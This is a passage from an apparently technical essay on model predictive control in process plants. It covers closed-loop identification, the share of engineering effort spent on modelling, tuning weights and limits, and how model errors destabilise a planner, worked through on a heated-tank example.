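The second distortion comes from disturbances. Suppose a cold draught takes 0.3 degrees from the tank at every step. Under the same controller, the temperature settles one degree below normal with the heater two units above normal. An engineer who compares draughty days with still ones will find the tank half a degree colder for each extra unit of heat, although an extra unit of heat eventually warms it by one degree. The controller was adding heat in response to the draught, at two units per degree below normal, and the engineer has mistaken the inverse of that rule for the plant's response to heat. A human operator who adjusts a valve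 whenever the temperature drifts distorts the data in the same way.

Moving the setpoint during the test solves much of the problem, because the engineer chooses those moves independently of any draught. If r is the change in setpoint, the heat becomes u = 2·(r − y), and the tank obeys

y(k+1) = 0.7·y(k) + 0.2·r(k)

Jørgensen and Lee describe three ways to recover the plant from such a test. The indirect method fits this combined equation and then removes the controller by algebra. Dividing 0.2 by the controller's 2 gives b = 0.1, and adding 2 × 0.1 to 0.7 gives a = 0.9. The engineer has to know the controller exactly, because assuming it supplied four units per degree would give half the true b. Industrial controllers often contain overrides and limits that no single linear formula captures.

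The joint input-output method avoids this by measuring how both the heat and the temperature respond to the setpoint. When the setpoint rises by one degree, both eventually rise by 0.67, so their ratio gives the tank's true long-run response of one degree per unit of heat. The engineer doesn't need to know the controller's formula, but the standard method assumes the controller is linear.

The direct method ignores the controller and fits a model to the plant's inputs and outputs as usual. It works with any kind of controller, but the disturbance model has to have the right form. Otherwise, part of the disturbance's effect ends up in the plant's coefficients, and more data will not remove it. Jørgensen and Lee warn that a popular industrial method, least-squares fitting of a long list of response coefficients with no disturbance model, gives biased results on closed-loop data. Larger test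 signals reduce the bias.

A small, deliberate change in the setpoint can make estimates of a plant's parameters much more precise. In *Minimal Required Excitation for Closed-Loop Identification*, Shardt and Huang simulated a heated tank under feedback. Its time constant, a measure of how slowly it responds, was 200 seconds. When the setpoint never moved, random disturbances were the only source of information, and the estimates of the time constant had a standard deviation of about 90 seconds. One step in the setpoint reduced it to about 5.5 seconds. The real difference was larger, because Shardt and Huang had discarded estimates above 400 seconds, about 20 per signal, all of them from cases without a setpoint step.

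Feedback during a test also has advantages. Zhu describes a deethanizer, a distillation column that separates ethane and lighter gases from heavier ones, in which one temperature has to stay within about 6 °C. During a 55-hour open-loop test, that temperature wandered over some 20 degrees, the column flooded, and an operator had to take over. The controller built on the resulting model performed poorly. For the second test, the engineers left an existing controller in charge of the temperature and moved its setpoint. The temperature stayed within 7 degrees over 53 hours, and the MPC controller built from these data went into service smoothly. This is a single column, and the first test had also used steps that were too large, so the case is better evidence of feedback's practical value than of any statistical advantage.

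Zhu also gives a reason to expect closed-loop data to produce better models of columns that make very pure products. Several outputs of these columns tend to move together, and the controller must be able to move them apart. Suppose an input raises one output by 1.00 and another by 0.98. If a test that moves one input at a time measures each figure only to within 5 percent, the difference between them is lost. Feedback moves several inputs together in the combinations that separate the outputs, so closed-loop data contain more information about that difference.

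### A model that suits its controller

A model can predict well overall and still fail in a controller, or predict badly and work. *Identification for Control* (Gevers, 2005) gives a simple example of a model that predicts badly but works. Under a constant positive input, the plant's output settles at the value of the input, while the model's output climbs forever. The plant's transfer function is 1/(s+1), and the model's is 1/s. The model therefore predicts the uncontrolled plant very badly.

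If a controller sets the input to K times the gap between target and output, the real output settles at K/(K+1) of the target, while the model predicts that it will reach the target exactly. With K = 100, the plant reaches 99 percent of the target and its speed differs from the model's by 1 percent, so the model is adequate. With K = 1, the plant reaches only half the target, so the same model is useless for that controller.

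In an example from Ljung's lecture, a plant has one slow response and another twenty times faster. A model with only the slow response fitted the test data well and passed validation. But when Ljung used it to design a fast controller, the simulated system became unstable, because the controller acted at speeds where the missing response mattered. The test data contained little information about the plant's behavior at those speeds, and a plot of the model's estimated uncertainty would have shown that.

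The model therefore has to be accurate at the speeds and in the operating range where the controller will act. Engineers call fitting a model for this purpose "identification for control". This is difficult because nobody knows exactly where the controller will act until it has been designed, and designing it requires the model. Engineers usually fit a model, design a controller, run it, collect data while it runs, and then repeat the process with the new data. Gevers warns that this loop may not converge and can produce an unstable controller.

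Accounts differ on how widely industry adopted this. Gevers describes a remarkably fast transfer into practice, helped by process engineers who had never liked switching off their controllers for a test. Jørgensen and Lee, writing a few years earlier, doubted that industry at large had seriously considered it.

The best-known theoretical support for closed-loop identification comes from Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*. They judged a model by how far the controller built from it falls short of the ideal controller, the one an engineer would design with perfect knowledge of the plant. They proved that closed-loop operation gives the best data by this measure, and that for two common kinds of controller, the ideal controller is the best one to run during the test. Since designing that controller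 requires already knowing the plant, they proposed that the engineer collect some data in open loop, design a provisional controller, and collect the rest while it runs. With enough data, this gives better results than running the whole test in open loop.

The proof has several conditions:

- The plant is linear, and the chosen model form can describe it exactly, so that all error comes from noise.
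- The design uses the disturbance model as well as the plant model.
- The controller's behavior at each frequency depends smoothly on the model at that same frequency.
- The engineer uses the direct method.

Hjalmarsson and colleagues say that the smoothness condition generally fails for linear quadratic Gaussian control. MPC is closely related to that method, so the theorem does not directly cover MPC.

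They also simulated a simple plant with 1,000 samples per test. Open-loop data led to a performance loss 14 times larger than did data gathered under the ideal controller, and 74 times larger with a weaker test signal. However, the feedback had also raised the input variance by factors of about 9 and 54. When the input variances were equal, the ideal test still gave an improvement of more than 50 percent. The practical version came close to the ideal for most ways of dividing the test time. When the open-loop part was too short, the provisional controller sometimes made the plant unstable, and the averages exclude those runs.

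Ljung's lecture shows that open-loop tests give the most accurate plant model when the limit is on how much the input may vary. Closed-loop tests have the advantage when the limit is on the output, or when the controller also uses the disturbance model. On a refinery column the output is usually what has to stay within bounds, as it was on the deethanizer, so the practical case for closed-loop testing is stronger than the theorem's narrow conditions suggest.

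This makes it harder to treat the parts of MPC separately, because the controller that runs during the identification experiment affects what can be learned from the data, and the controller used afterward determines which model errors matter. The test proposed earlier for whether better planning adds much was to replace the optimizer and keep the model. But if the new optimizer drives the plant harder, the plant may enter a region where the old model was never accurate, and a poor result could then be caused by the model.

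## Where the engineering effort goes

Engineers have put numbers on the claim that the model is the hardest part of MPC to obtain. The highest estimate is from Jørgensen and Lee, who wrote in 2002 that identification accounts for "as much as 80-90% of the cost and time involved" in designing a control system. They count everything from the plant test to validation as identification. They give no data or source for the figure, and "as much as" makes it an upper bound rather than an average. The sentence also opens a review of identification research, and reviewers have good reason to stress their subject's importance.

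Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou (2009) give a lower share in *MPC*, an account of industrial practice. They say that testing and identification often take more than half of a project's time, and that models take up 50 to 70 percent of the work of commissioning, the two or three weeks in which engineers switch the controller on and adjust it. They report no measurements either.

### Who makes the claim, and on what basis

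Other papers make the claim without giving a number and cite earlier work to support it. Zhu and Patwardhan, in *Towards a Low Cost and High Performance MPC*, call modeling and identification the most difficult and time-consuming work in an industrial project, citing a 1993 paper by Richalet and an earlier paper by Zhu. Tona and Bader, in *Efficient System Identification for Model Predictive Control with the ISIAC Software*, describe much the same view as "generally acknowledged" and cite the same Richalet paper, along with one by Ogunnaike. Richalet helped develop IDCOM and knew the work at first hand, but because both papers rely on him, they are not independent evidence for the claim.

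Newer papers repeat the claim in the same way. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics for model predictive control* (2017) presents a method that fits short nonlinear equations to data, and calls identification the "most challenging aspect of MPC". *SINDy with Control* (2021), a tutorial on the same method, calls it the major challenge, citing an earlier paper. The tutorial also reports that simple models fitted this way did nearly as well under MPC as a full nonlinear model and took surprisingly little time to train, which is hard to reconcile with the claim.

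Some of these writers have a commercial interest. Tona and Bader's paper presents their own identification package, and Zhu's employer sells one. They gain if customers believe that identification is expensive and that software can make it cheaper. They have also seen many more plant tests than most people, so their interest is a reason to treat their claims with caution but not to dismiss them. Patwardhan, who put his name to the same statement, worked for Saudi Aramco, which buys such software.

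The numbers are therefore experienced people's estimates, and no paper in this chain reports timing a set of projects. Agreement among practitioners is evidence that identification takes a large share of the effort, but it is poor evidence for any particular percentage.

### Why a refinery test takes weeks

Zhu and Patwardhan describe a case in which Saudi Aramco had to renew the model of a crude unit at its Ras Tanura refinery. The controller had 18 inputs, and the unit took two hours to settle after a change. A conventional test changes one input at a time, usually in 8 to 15 steps, each held for the full two hours. Testing all 18 inputs this way takes 288 to 540 hours, or about 12 to 22 days. The company estimated that a conventional test would take two to three weeks, so the number of inputs and the settling time account for nearly all of the estimate.

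The engineers instead moved all the inputs together while the old controller kept running. They finished in 4.5 days, after a day or two connecting the software. After four days, only 51 percent of the 169 responses in the model had one of the two grades that Zhu and Patwardhan consider good enough for control. Some inputs gave no accurate model because of process problems, such as possible fouling.

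A plant that settles in half a second would get through the same one-at-a-time steps in little more than two minutes. Refinery engineers therefore spend weeks on a test partly because refineries respond slowly. Tona and Bader list slow responses among the reasons identification is harder in the process industries than elsewhere, along with large units whose variables interact strongly, unmeasured disturbances, and tight operating limits. Some of these would also trouble a robot's designers, but slow responses mostly would not.

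Faster tests also reduce identification's share of project time. If identification took 85 percent of a project and the time it took fell to a quarter while the other work took as long as before, its share would fall to 59 percent. Jørgensen and Lee's figure and the one from Darby and colleagues could therefore both be roughly right for their own dates.

A few projects have largely avoided the plant test. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Distillation Model-Predictive Control Projects*, a report by engineers on their own work, describes controllers for gas plants and distillation columns, including some for BP. The engineers matched an existing simulator to steady-state plant data, changed its inputs one by one, and recorded how far each output moved. The controller learned the timing of the responses while it ran. The engineers report that every project was highly successful,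 but because the simulator already existed, part of the modeling cost fell outside the project's budget.

### Office buildings

Research on buildings provides better evidence because it has weighed costs against benefits. *Model Predictive Climate Control of a Swiss Office Building* (2016) reports on seven months of MPC in a fully occupied building. The controller ran reliably and kept the occupants comfortable. Simulations suggested that it used energy better and provided more comfort than the controller it replaced. Even so, the paper concludes that savings in operating costs alone probably would not justify the initial investment in similar buildings.

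The paper lists four developments that could make MPC worth its cost in buildings: investment in a general software framework for running it, investment in a software tool for modeling how a building heats and cools, higher energy prices, and growing demand for buildings that can shift their electricity use. Modeling was therefore only one of the costs that stood in the way.

Refineries can afford a modeling cost that an office cannot. The $150,000 a year that Richalet and colleagues estimated for one column would pay for a long plant test. Zhu and Patwardhan attribute the small number of MPC applications outside refining and petrochemicals to the technical difficulty of the projects, especially modeling, and to the shortage of people who can do them. All these industries had access to the optimizer, so this explanation supports the view that the cost of a model has limited where MPC spread.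 That limit is economic, though, since the Swiss controller worked well once someone had paid for its model.

### Keeping a controller useful

MPC controllers still need engineering work after they go into service. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, companies commonly find that an MPC application delivers only half its original value within three years, and within five years they often start a new project that closely resembles the first. The article cites an average uptime of 86 percent from a Shell survey and 77 percent, equivalent to about 84 days off a year, from a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon.

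Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues (2015), in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, attribute the decline to changes in the feedstock, worn instruments and equipment, and new ways of operating the plant. They cite a 2010 survey by Kano and Ogawa in which 33 percent of Japanese MPC users identified responding to such deterioration as a major problem. This figure measures how many users were concerned, but not how many hours they spent on the problem.

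Zhu and Patwardhan say the main maintenance task is re-identifying the model. But other faults can look like a bad model. Darby and colleagues mention a sticking valve upstream that makes the whole unit cycle, and an engineer who responds with a new plant test wastes the effort. *Model life extension for continuous process* (2023) points out that engineers choose the horizon partly from the delay between an input and its effect. If a change in the plant alters that delay, they may have to redesign the controller as well as re-identify the model.

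An expert usually identifies the first model, but later repairs often go to a plant engineer who does this work only occasionally. Forbes and colleagues found that many practitioners therefore choose a very simple model with three numbers for each response: how far the output finally moves, how long it takes to start moving, and how quickly it then gets there. A non-specialist can judge whether these numbers are plausible. Practitioners accept a slightly worse model initially because the plant's own staff can maintain it.

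Vendors are reducing some of this burden by automating much of the re-testing. But Saudi Aramco, with more than 100 MPC controllers at 20 facilities, still relied on a small group of experienced engineers to oversee them all. Counting only the effort up to commissioning leaves out this work and probably understates the model's share of the lifetime cost, because the plant drifts away from its model over the years while the optimizer keeps solving the same kind of quadratic program.

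### Deciding what the plant is

*The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (Bitmead, 2025) opens with a remark from a 2003 lecture by the control theorist Karl Åström: "The cardinal sin in control is to believe that the plant is given". Bitmead uses it against people who hope to skip modeling and design controllers straight from whatever data they have. He also says that control design includes choosing and placing sensors and actuators and setting the economic and operating goals. On this view, engineers partly decide what the plant is before they model it.

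An example from Bitmead's work shows how the two jobs mix. At an Australian sugar mill, rollers crushed cane that fell through a chute. The controller could set the roller speed and the opening of a flap at the bottom of the chute. It had to keep the height of cane in the chute within limits and the roller torque high. For years the mill had used two separate controllers, one that adjusted the speed to correct the height and another that adjusted the flap to correct the torque. Both pairings agreed with physical intuition and the engineers' experience.

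Repeated experiments suggested instead that the flap mostly set the height of the cane in the chute, the roller speed mostly set the torque, and the flap had almost no effect on torque. The engineers doubted this, so the team ran the mill without feedback for about eight minutes and moved the flap. The cane rose, but the torque barely changed. The old arrangement had worked only indirectly. When cane piled up, the first controller sped up the rollers, the torque fell, and the second controller then opened the flap.

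Developing a better controller took two identification experiments, with deliberate disturbances as large as 30 percent of the full speed range. Two new controllers gave disappointing results in trials before the mill accepted a third. The design calculation was standard (linear quadratic Gaussian control, not MPC), so the effort went into finding out which variables affected which. The case supports the claim that identification is hard, and shows that a wrong belief about which input belongs with which output can persist for years because feedback hides it.

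Before any test begins, engineers on an MPC project decide which quantities the controller will adjust directly, which it will control through those adjustments, and which it will only monitor. Sometimes the plant has no instrument for a quantity that matters. If a laboratory measures a product's quality only a few times a day, for example, the engineers need a second model that estimates quality from temperatures and pressures. Darby and colleagues add that the design problem includes the simple controllers on individual valves, which sit beneath MPC and carry out its commands.

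Engineers also have to decide how much of the plant one controller should cover. Darby and colleagues use the example of a catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. If the aim is to feed in as much oil as possible and the downstream columns limit the feed, one controller should cover the whole unit so that it can trade off one end against the other. If those columns never limit the feed, two smaller controllers are enough. Forbes and colleagues favor smaller controllers because when one performs badly, engineers have fewer responses to check and can switch it off while the others keep running. These choices depend on knowing which limits the unit will reach, which engineers can't learn from a better model-fitting program.

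### Limits

Once the variables are settled, somebody has to write down the limits, and an apparently harmless choice can stop the controller from working. Suppose the heated tank from the earlier examples, with coefficients 0.9 and 0.1, stands at 10 degrees. The heater can supply at most 20 units, and the engineer has told the controller never to let the temperature fall below 9. A door then opens, and the controller expects to lose 3 degrees in the next step. At full power the tank will reach

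0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 − 3 = 8 degrees

Every permitted plan breaks the limit, so the quadratic program has no solution. A sensible person would turn the heater up fully and accept 8 degrees, but the program doesn't include that fallback, so the optimizer returns no plan.

The usual remedy is a soft constraint, which allows the temperature to go below 9 but adds a penalty that grows with the shortfall. The program then has a solution, which is full power. Qin and Badgwell found that almost all the products they surveyed used soft limits for outputs. Three also offered hard limits, which could make some plants unstable. Two of those three let the engineer rank the hard limits, so that the controller could drop the least important when it could not meet them all. The engineer has to judge which limits matter most, because tests on the plant cannot determine the ranking.

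### Weights and prices

Weights cause more trouble because their effects are hard to foresee. Take the tank's controller that looks one step ahead, and add a charge for heat:

V = (0.9·y + 0.1·u − 10)² + q·u²

The engineer chooses q. Setting the slope of V to zero and solving for the temperature at which the tank stops changing gives 1/(0.1 + q).

| Weight on heat, q | Temperature at which the tank settles |
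|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 9.1 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.9 |

The model is exact and the optimizer finds the true minimum in every row. In the last row the tank is nearly cold because the engineer penalized heating too heavily. The engineer can't tell from the value 0.1 alone that it will halve the temperature.

Many industrial controllers instead penalize changes in the input, which brings the tank back to 10 degrees but requires an engineer to choose the penalty's weight. Forbes and colleagues show a controller with one input and one output under five weights from 0.1 to 1,000. The responses ranged from violent to sluggish, and an engineer who rejected the two most aggressive would still have to choose a weight between 10 and 1,000. Forbes and colleagues say that with several inputs and outputs, even experts struggle to find the right combination. They describe the work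 as trial and error, and in 2015 they knew of no method that adjusted the weights automatically while a controller ran. Vendors supply default values to help. Zhu and Patwardhan used simulations and experience to derive a rule for setting such defaults in refineries, and they warn that the right rule depends heavily on the industry.

Tuning is also hard to separate from modeling. In *Model Predictive Control – Past, Present and Future* (2013), a published conversation among control engineers, Darby says that tuning can't make up for a poor model, and that engineers often discover while tuning that the model is at fault. An estimate of the hours spent on each would therefore depend on when the engineer noticed the problem.

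Some of the numbers in the objective change much faster than the plant does. A refinery's model may last for years, while its owners' goals may change within a week. Darby and colleagues mention the seasonal choice between gasoline and diesel, a late shipment, and a storage tank that is nearly full. Planners elsewhere in the company make these decisions and pass them down, often through a human operator.

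A field test in a large office building in Berkeley, California, shows how much the objective can matter when the plant stays the same. *Commercial building HVAC demand flexibility with model predictive control* describes a controller tested under four electricity price schedules across four seasons. The researchers wrote the prices into the objective, and the controller moved heating and cooling away from the expensive hours. Compared with the building's existing rules, it cut demand by 40 to 65 percent and annual cost by up to 61 percent. Part of that saving came from the prices, since shifting demand saves little when every hour costs the same.

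### What the operators know

In the lecture post *At least it's an ethos?*, optimization researcher Recht (2026) argues that a designer who asks only for minimum cost will get "cheap, fragile garbage". Everything people care about has to go into the cost, the constraints or the search heuristics, as the penalty on peak power did in the Indiana house.

Plant operators are often the first to notice that a plan looks wrong. Forbes and colleagues give an example from a paper machine, where steam dries the sheet in two sections and instruments measure its moisture at two points. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target, and the second section reaches its maximum steam pressure. Two separate controllers would bring the first moisture back to target and leave the second one off. MPC over-dries the sheet at the first point to bring the second closer to target. This is the better plan under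 a squared objective, because errors of 1 at both points add up to 2, while errors of 0 at one and 2 at the other add up to 4.

It looks like an overreaction to an operator used to the separate controllers. Some operators switch the controller off when they do not understand it and leave it off for the rest of the shift. Others set an input's upper and lower limits close together, which Darby and colleagues call pinching. The controller then counts as running while doing very little, so uptime figures overstate its usefulness.

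Greg McMillan, another engineer in the 2013 conversation, says that operators will take a controller off-line even when its models are perfect if they do not understand it. The Aramco engineers saw clearly higher use at sites where operators had basic training in MPC and talked regularly with the engineers, which suggests that poor explanation is part of the problem. But an operator may also know something that the objective leaves out, and pinching is in effect a crude way to edit the constraints. If paper dried too far at the first point tended to tear, for example, the operator would be right to intervene, and the remedy would be a new limit in the controller.

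### The optimizer's share

These accounts of effort barely mention the optimizer because the vendor wrote it once and has sold it many times, so each project carries only a small part of its cost. Badgwell and Qin (2002), in *Industrial Model Predictive Control*, list seven steps in designing and tuning a controller, and none of them involves writing an optimizer. The engineers choose the variables, test the plant, derive the model, configure the controller, try it in simulation, check its predictions on the plant, and commission it.

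Identification would therefore take a large share of the budget even if the optimizer had been far harder to create. The percentages measure the cost of moving an existing controller to one more plant, so they are relevant to the second and third steps of the argument about planners, which concern what changes between plants and what is hard to get. They are of little use for judging whether a better optimizer would improve the result.

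Darby and colleagues call the MPC algorithm mature and say that stating the objectives, selecting the measurements and structuring the controller are less systematic. Forbes and colleagues think that many industries need easier-to-use software more than better algorithms. They cite Qin and Badgwell's survey for the similar view that research on control engineering issues such as stability matters far more to practitioners than greater algorithmic complexity. But Badgwell and Qin's 2002 list of the most significant challenges includes fast and reliable real-time optimization, along with nonlinear models, disturbance modeling, and criteria for deciding when MPC is worth its cost. The judgement that the algorithm is good enough comes mostly from refineries and chemical plants with linear models, where the search is easy.

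The accounts suggest that, for those plants, the model takes the largest part of the initial work and much of the upkeep, though nobody has shown that it takes 80 percent. Specifying the task takes the next largest share and never quite finishes, because prices, limits and priorities keep changing. The third step of the argument, that the model is the hard thing to get, leaves out this second job. Better tests and software can reduce the work of building a model, but a plant test can only show how the tank's temperature responds to heat, not how much a degree of warmth is worth to the people who pay for the heat.

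## What a wrong model does to a planner

So far the tank's controller has planned with a model that was exact or wrong only by a rounding error. Models of working plants are never that accurate, because heaters foul and plant tests are noisy. The optimizer may then find the best plan for a tank that differs from the real one. The harm depends on the kind and size of the error, and on how hard the controller drives the plant.

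### A heater stronger than the model assumes

Keep the model y(k+1) = 0.9·y(k) + 0.1·u(k), and suppose that the real tank obeys

y(k+1) = 0.9·y(k) + 0.1·r·u(k)

Here r is the heater's true gain divided by the modelled one, so r = 1.5 means that each unit of heat does 50 percent more than the model predicts. To isolate the effect of this error, remove the heater's limits and let the controller cool the tank as well, by choosing a negative u. The controller looks one step ahead and chooses the input that makes its forecast equal to the target of 10 degrees:

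u = 100 − 9·y

Putting this into the real tank's equation gives

y(k+1) = 0.9·(1 − r)·y(k) + 10·r

Each step multiplies the tank's distance from its resting temperature by 0.9·(1 − r). The temperature settles if that factor lies between −1 and 1. The factor reaches −1 at r = 1 + 1/0.9, or about 2.11, so the temperature will still settle if the heater is twice as strong as the model assumes.

It will rest at the wrong temperature, however. Setting y(k+1) equal to y(k) gives

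y = 10·r / (0.1 + 0.9·r)

For r = 1.5 this is 10.34 degrees, 3.4 percent too high. At that temperature the controller supplies about 6.9 units, and 0.9 × 10.34 + 0.15 × 6.9 gives 10.34 again, as it should. For r = 0.5 the tank settles at 9.09 degrees, 9 percent too low. A 50 percent error in the model produces a 3 or 9 percent error in the temperature, although the controller never compares its forecasts with what happened and only starts each plan from a new measurement.

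### Carrying the last error forward

The usual way to remove the offset is the feedback correction described earlier, which adds the last forecast's error to the next forecast. For this tank the error is

d(k) = y(k) − [0.9·y(k−1) + 0.1·u(k−1)] = 0.1·(r − 1)·u(k−1)

The controller now chooses the input u(k) that makes 0.9·y(k) + 0.1·u(k) + d(k) equal 10. If the tank's temperature settles, it must settle at 10 degrees, because the forecast plus its last error then equals the measured temperature, and the controller has set that sum to 10.

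Whether it comes to rest is another matter. Write e for the distance from 10 degrees. Combining the controller's rule with the tank's equation gives

e(k+1) = −1.9·(r − 1)·e(k) + 0.9·(r − 1)·e(k−1)

At the edge of stability, the temperature swings by the same amount above and below the target on alternate steps. Putting e(k−1) = −1, e(k) = 1 and e(k+1) = −1 into the equation gives 2.8·(r − 1) = 1, so r is about 1.36. The swings grow above that value. The correction removes the offset but lowers the largest tolerable r from 2.11 to 1.36.

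The table shows a tank that starts at 0 degrees with the heater off and r = 1.5. The last two columns are for variants explained below.

| Step | No correction | Last error carried forward | Same, with a penalty on moves | Model left to run on its own forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 11.1 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 21.0 | 11.1 | 11.3 |
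| 4 | 9.9 | −4.6 | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 28.9 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 10.3 | −14.5 | 9.9 | 9.8 |

The correction fails because it treats the error as a constant shift, when the error is proportional to the heat. In the first step the controller supplies 100 units of heat and the tank ends 5 degrees above the forecast. The controller therefore adds 5 degrees to its next forecast and chooses strong cooling. But the equipment also cools more strongly than modelled, so the tank ends far below the forecast. The controller then lowers its next forecast just as it switches back to heating.

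The products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed typically let the model run on from its own past forecasts and correct it by comparing its output with the plant's, whereas the controller above restarts the model from each measurement. When the tank's target changes, the surveyed method multiplies the distance from the target by 1 − r at each step. The loop is therefore stable up to r = 2 and tolerates a worse model, but it responds more slowly to some disturbances. Suppose the model is exact and a door left open takes 0.3 degrees from the tank at every step. With the controller that restarts its model, the tank is back at 10 degrees on the second step. With the surveyed method, the temperature goes 9.70, 9.73, 9.76, and takes seven steps to halve the gap. Qin and Badgwell cite research that found the same slow response in commercial controllers when a disturbance enters on the input side of the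 plant, as a draught does here.

### Penalizing large moves

Another remedy is the penalty on input changes that many industrial controllers already include. For the tank, the objective becomes

V = (forecast − 10)² + w·(0.1·Δu)²

Here Δu is the change in heat since the last step, and the forecast includes the carried-forward error. Setting the slope of V to zero and repeating the derivation gives the same equation for e, with r replaced by r/(1 + w), so the limit on r rises from 1.36 to 1.36·(1 + w). With w = 1 the tank settles for any r up to about 2.71, which is why the penalized column of the table converges.

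The penalty makes control worse when the model is right. With r = 1 and no penalty, the tank goes from 0 to 10 degrees in one step. With w = 1 it overshoots to 12 degrees and takes six steps to get within half a degree of 10 and stay there. A controller that looked further ahead could plan a gentler approach. The limits of 1.36 and 2.71 are specific to this tank and this one-step plan.

The algebra also shows that the penalized controller behaves exactly like an unpenalized one whose model overstates the heater's strength by a factor of 1 + w. Underestimating the gain is thus more dangerous than overestimating it. If the real heater is half as strong as modelled, the tank reaches its target temperature slowly, with some overshoot, but if it is 1.5 times as strong, the temperature swings grow without limit. An engineer who knows only a range for the gain does better to use the high end in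 the model.

### The errors that feedback forgives and the ones it does not

Ljung calls feedback both "forgiving" and "demanding", since a model only needs to be reliable at the speeds where the controller acts. Comparing the model with the plant in open loop is therefore a poor guide to how the two will behave under control.

Gevers, in *Modelling, Identification and Control*, credits the control theorist R. E. Skelton with two principles about the effects of model error, and illustrates one of them with the transfer functions 1/(s+1) and 1/((s+1)(0.1s+1)). The second adds a lag of a tenth of a second. After a step in the input, their outputs never differ by more than 8 percent of the final value. They also behave much alike under a gentle controller that sets the input equal to the gap between target and output. If the controller multiplies the gap by 100, the output of the simpler plant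 rises smoothly to its resting value in about a twentieth of a second, while the other overshoots by 58 percent and oscillates for more than half a second.

Skelton's other principle is that, conversely, a model can be very wrong in open loop and still match the plant under feedback, as 1/s did for 1/(s+1) in the earlier discussion of identification for control. Gevers gives the example of the Philips compact disc player, which has to keep a laser spot on the track and in focus. Detailed physical modelling would have produced a model of order about 150. Engineers instead fitted one of order 16, choosing the fit to suit the controller, and achieved excellent control.

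With the correction in place, the loop is stable only if r is above zero. If the heater cooled the tank, the controller would respond to every fall in temperature by cooling the tank further. Few engineers would get the sign of a heater wrong, but on plants with several inputs the sign of the response can depend on a small difference between nearly equal numbers. Suppose one heater warms two thermometers by 1.00 degree per unit, and a second heater warms them by 1.00 and 0.98. To raise the first thermometer by one degree without moving the other, the controller has to set the heaters to −49 and 50 units. If the last coefficient is really 1.02, an error of 4 percent, the plan raises the first thermometer by one degree and the second by two, so the difference between them changes in the wrong direction.

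Qin and Badgwell describe a simulated catalytic cracking unit in which an oxygen analyzer fails, leaving the controller with two temperatures that respond almost identically to the inputs. One product's controller detected this with a built-in check and went on controlling only the more important temperature. With the check switched off, it made erratic and unacceptable moves. Honeywell's controller handled the same problem by ignoring combinations of inputs that hardly move the plant, and Aspen's relied on the penalty for moving the inputs. With either method, the controller won't separately control outputs whose difference the model barely captures.

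### What a wrong linear model costs

A controller follows the certainty-equivalence principle when it treats its fitted model as the truth, as the tank's does. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved how much this can cost. Their plant is linear and subject to random disturbances, its inputs and outputs have no limits, and the controller minimizes a known quadratic objective over an unlimited future. If the errors in the model's coefficients are no larger than ε, then

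extra cost ≤ C·ε²

where the extra cost is relative to a controller that knows the plant perfectly, and C depends on the plant and the objective. Halving the model's error cuts the guaranteed loss to a quarter. Since the error of a fitted model typically shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, four times as much data also cuts the loss to a quarter.

The square appears because the objective is flat at its minimum, so a small error in the input makes the result only slightly worse. The tank shows the same pattern, although its objective lacks the penalty on heat that the theorem requires. Suppose random draughts disturb the tank around 10 degrees, and the engineer knows how much heat holds it there, so there is no offset to correct. The average squared distance from the target is 1/(1 − 0.81·(r − 1)²) times its value with an exact model.

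| True gain divided by modelled gain | Increase in average squared error |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.8% |
| 1.2 | 3.3% |
| 1.4 | 15% |
| 1.8 | 108% |
| 2.0 | 426% |
| 2.1 | 4,925% |

Doubling the error from 10 to 20 percent roughly quadruples the loss, as expected from the theorem. Near the stability limit, the loss grows much faster than this. Mania and colleagues' guarantee applies only when ε is already small, and how small depends on the plant. The constant in their guarantee is also enormous (one version contains a measure of the plant's size raised to the fifteenth power), so the theorem is better evidence of how loss shrinks as the model improves than of how much loss to expect.

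The theorem leaves out the horizon and limits that MPC has. *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control* (Liu, Shi and De Schutter, 2024) covers nonlinear plants with limits on the inputs. Its bound on the extra cost has one part that shrinks as the horizon grows, because a longer plan takes in more of the future, and another that grows with the horizon whenever the model is wrong. The second part grows in proportion to the horizon if the plant damps small differences, as the tank does by a tenth per step, and exponentially if the plant magnifies them. The bound therefore favors the longest horizon when the model is exact and an intermediate one when it is wrong.

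Liu and colleagues assume no limits on the outputs, no outside disturbances, and no model error that changes the plant's resting point. The tank aimed at 10 degrees violates the last assumption, which is why it had an offset. They also simulated a small nonlinear system with horizons from 5 to 30 steps and many different true plants at the same distance from the model. The cost changed more with the direction of the model error than with the horizon. The tank's lopsided response to r = 0.5 and r = 1.5 is a simple example. Liu and colleagues warn that the horizon their bound recommends may bring no significant advantage, and suggest using it only as a starting point for tuning.

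### Errors that accumulate along a plan

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from rewards, have a standard result about long plans called the simulation lemma. It covers any environment that moves between states with certain probabilities, which includes plants far less tidy than a linear one. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as follows. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. The model's rewards are off by at most ε_R. Its probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most ε_T in total, which means that it puts a share ε_T/2 of the probability in the wrong place. If the same rule for choosing actions runs in the model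 and in the real environment, the two totals of discounted reward differ by at most

ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ·ε_T / (2·(1 − γ)²)

Errors in the transition probabilities matter more, because their effect grows with the square of the effective horizon. One wrong transition can affect every reward that follows it.

Lobel and Parr show that this formula overstates the worst possible error for long horizons, because the total probability it counts as misplaced can exceed 100 percent. They derive a smaller bound and prove that no better one exists under the same conditions. The table gives the worst possible error, as a share of the largest possible total reward, for a model with perfect rewards that misplaces 1 percent of the probability at each step.

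| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Standard lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
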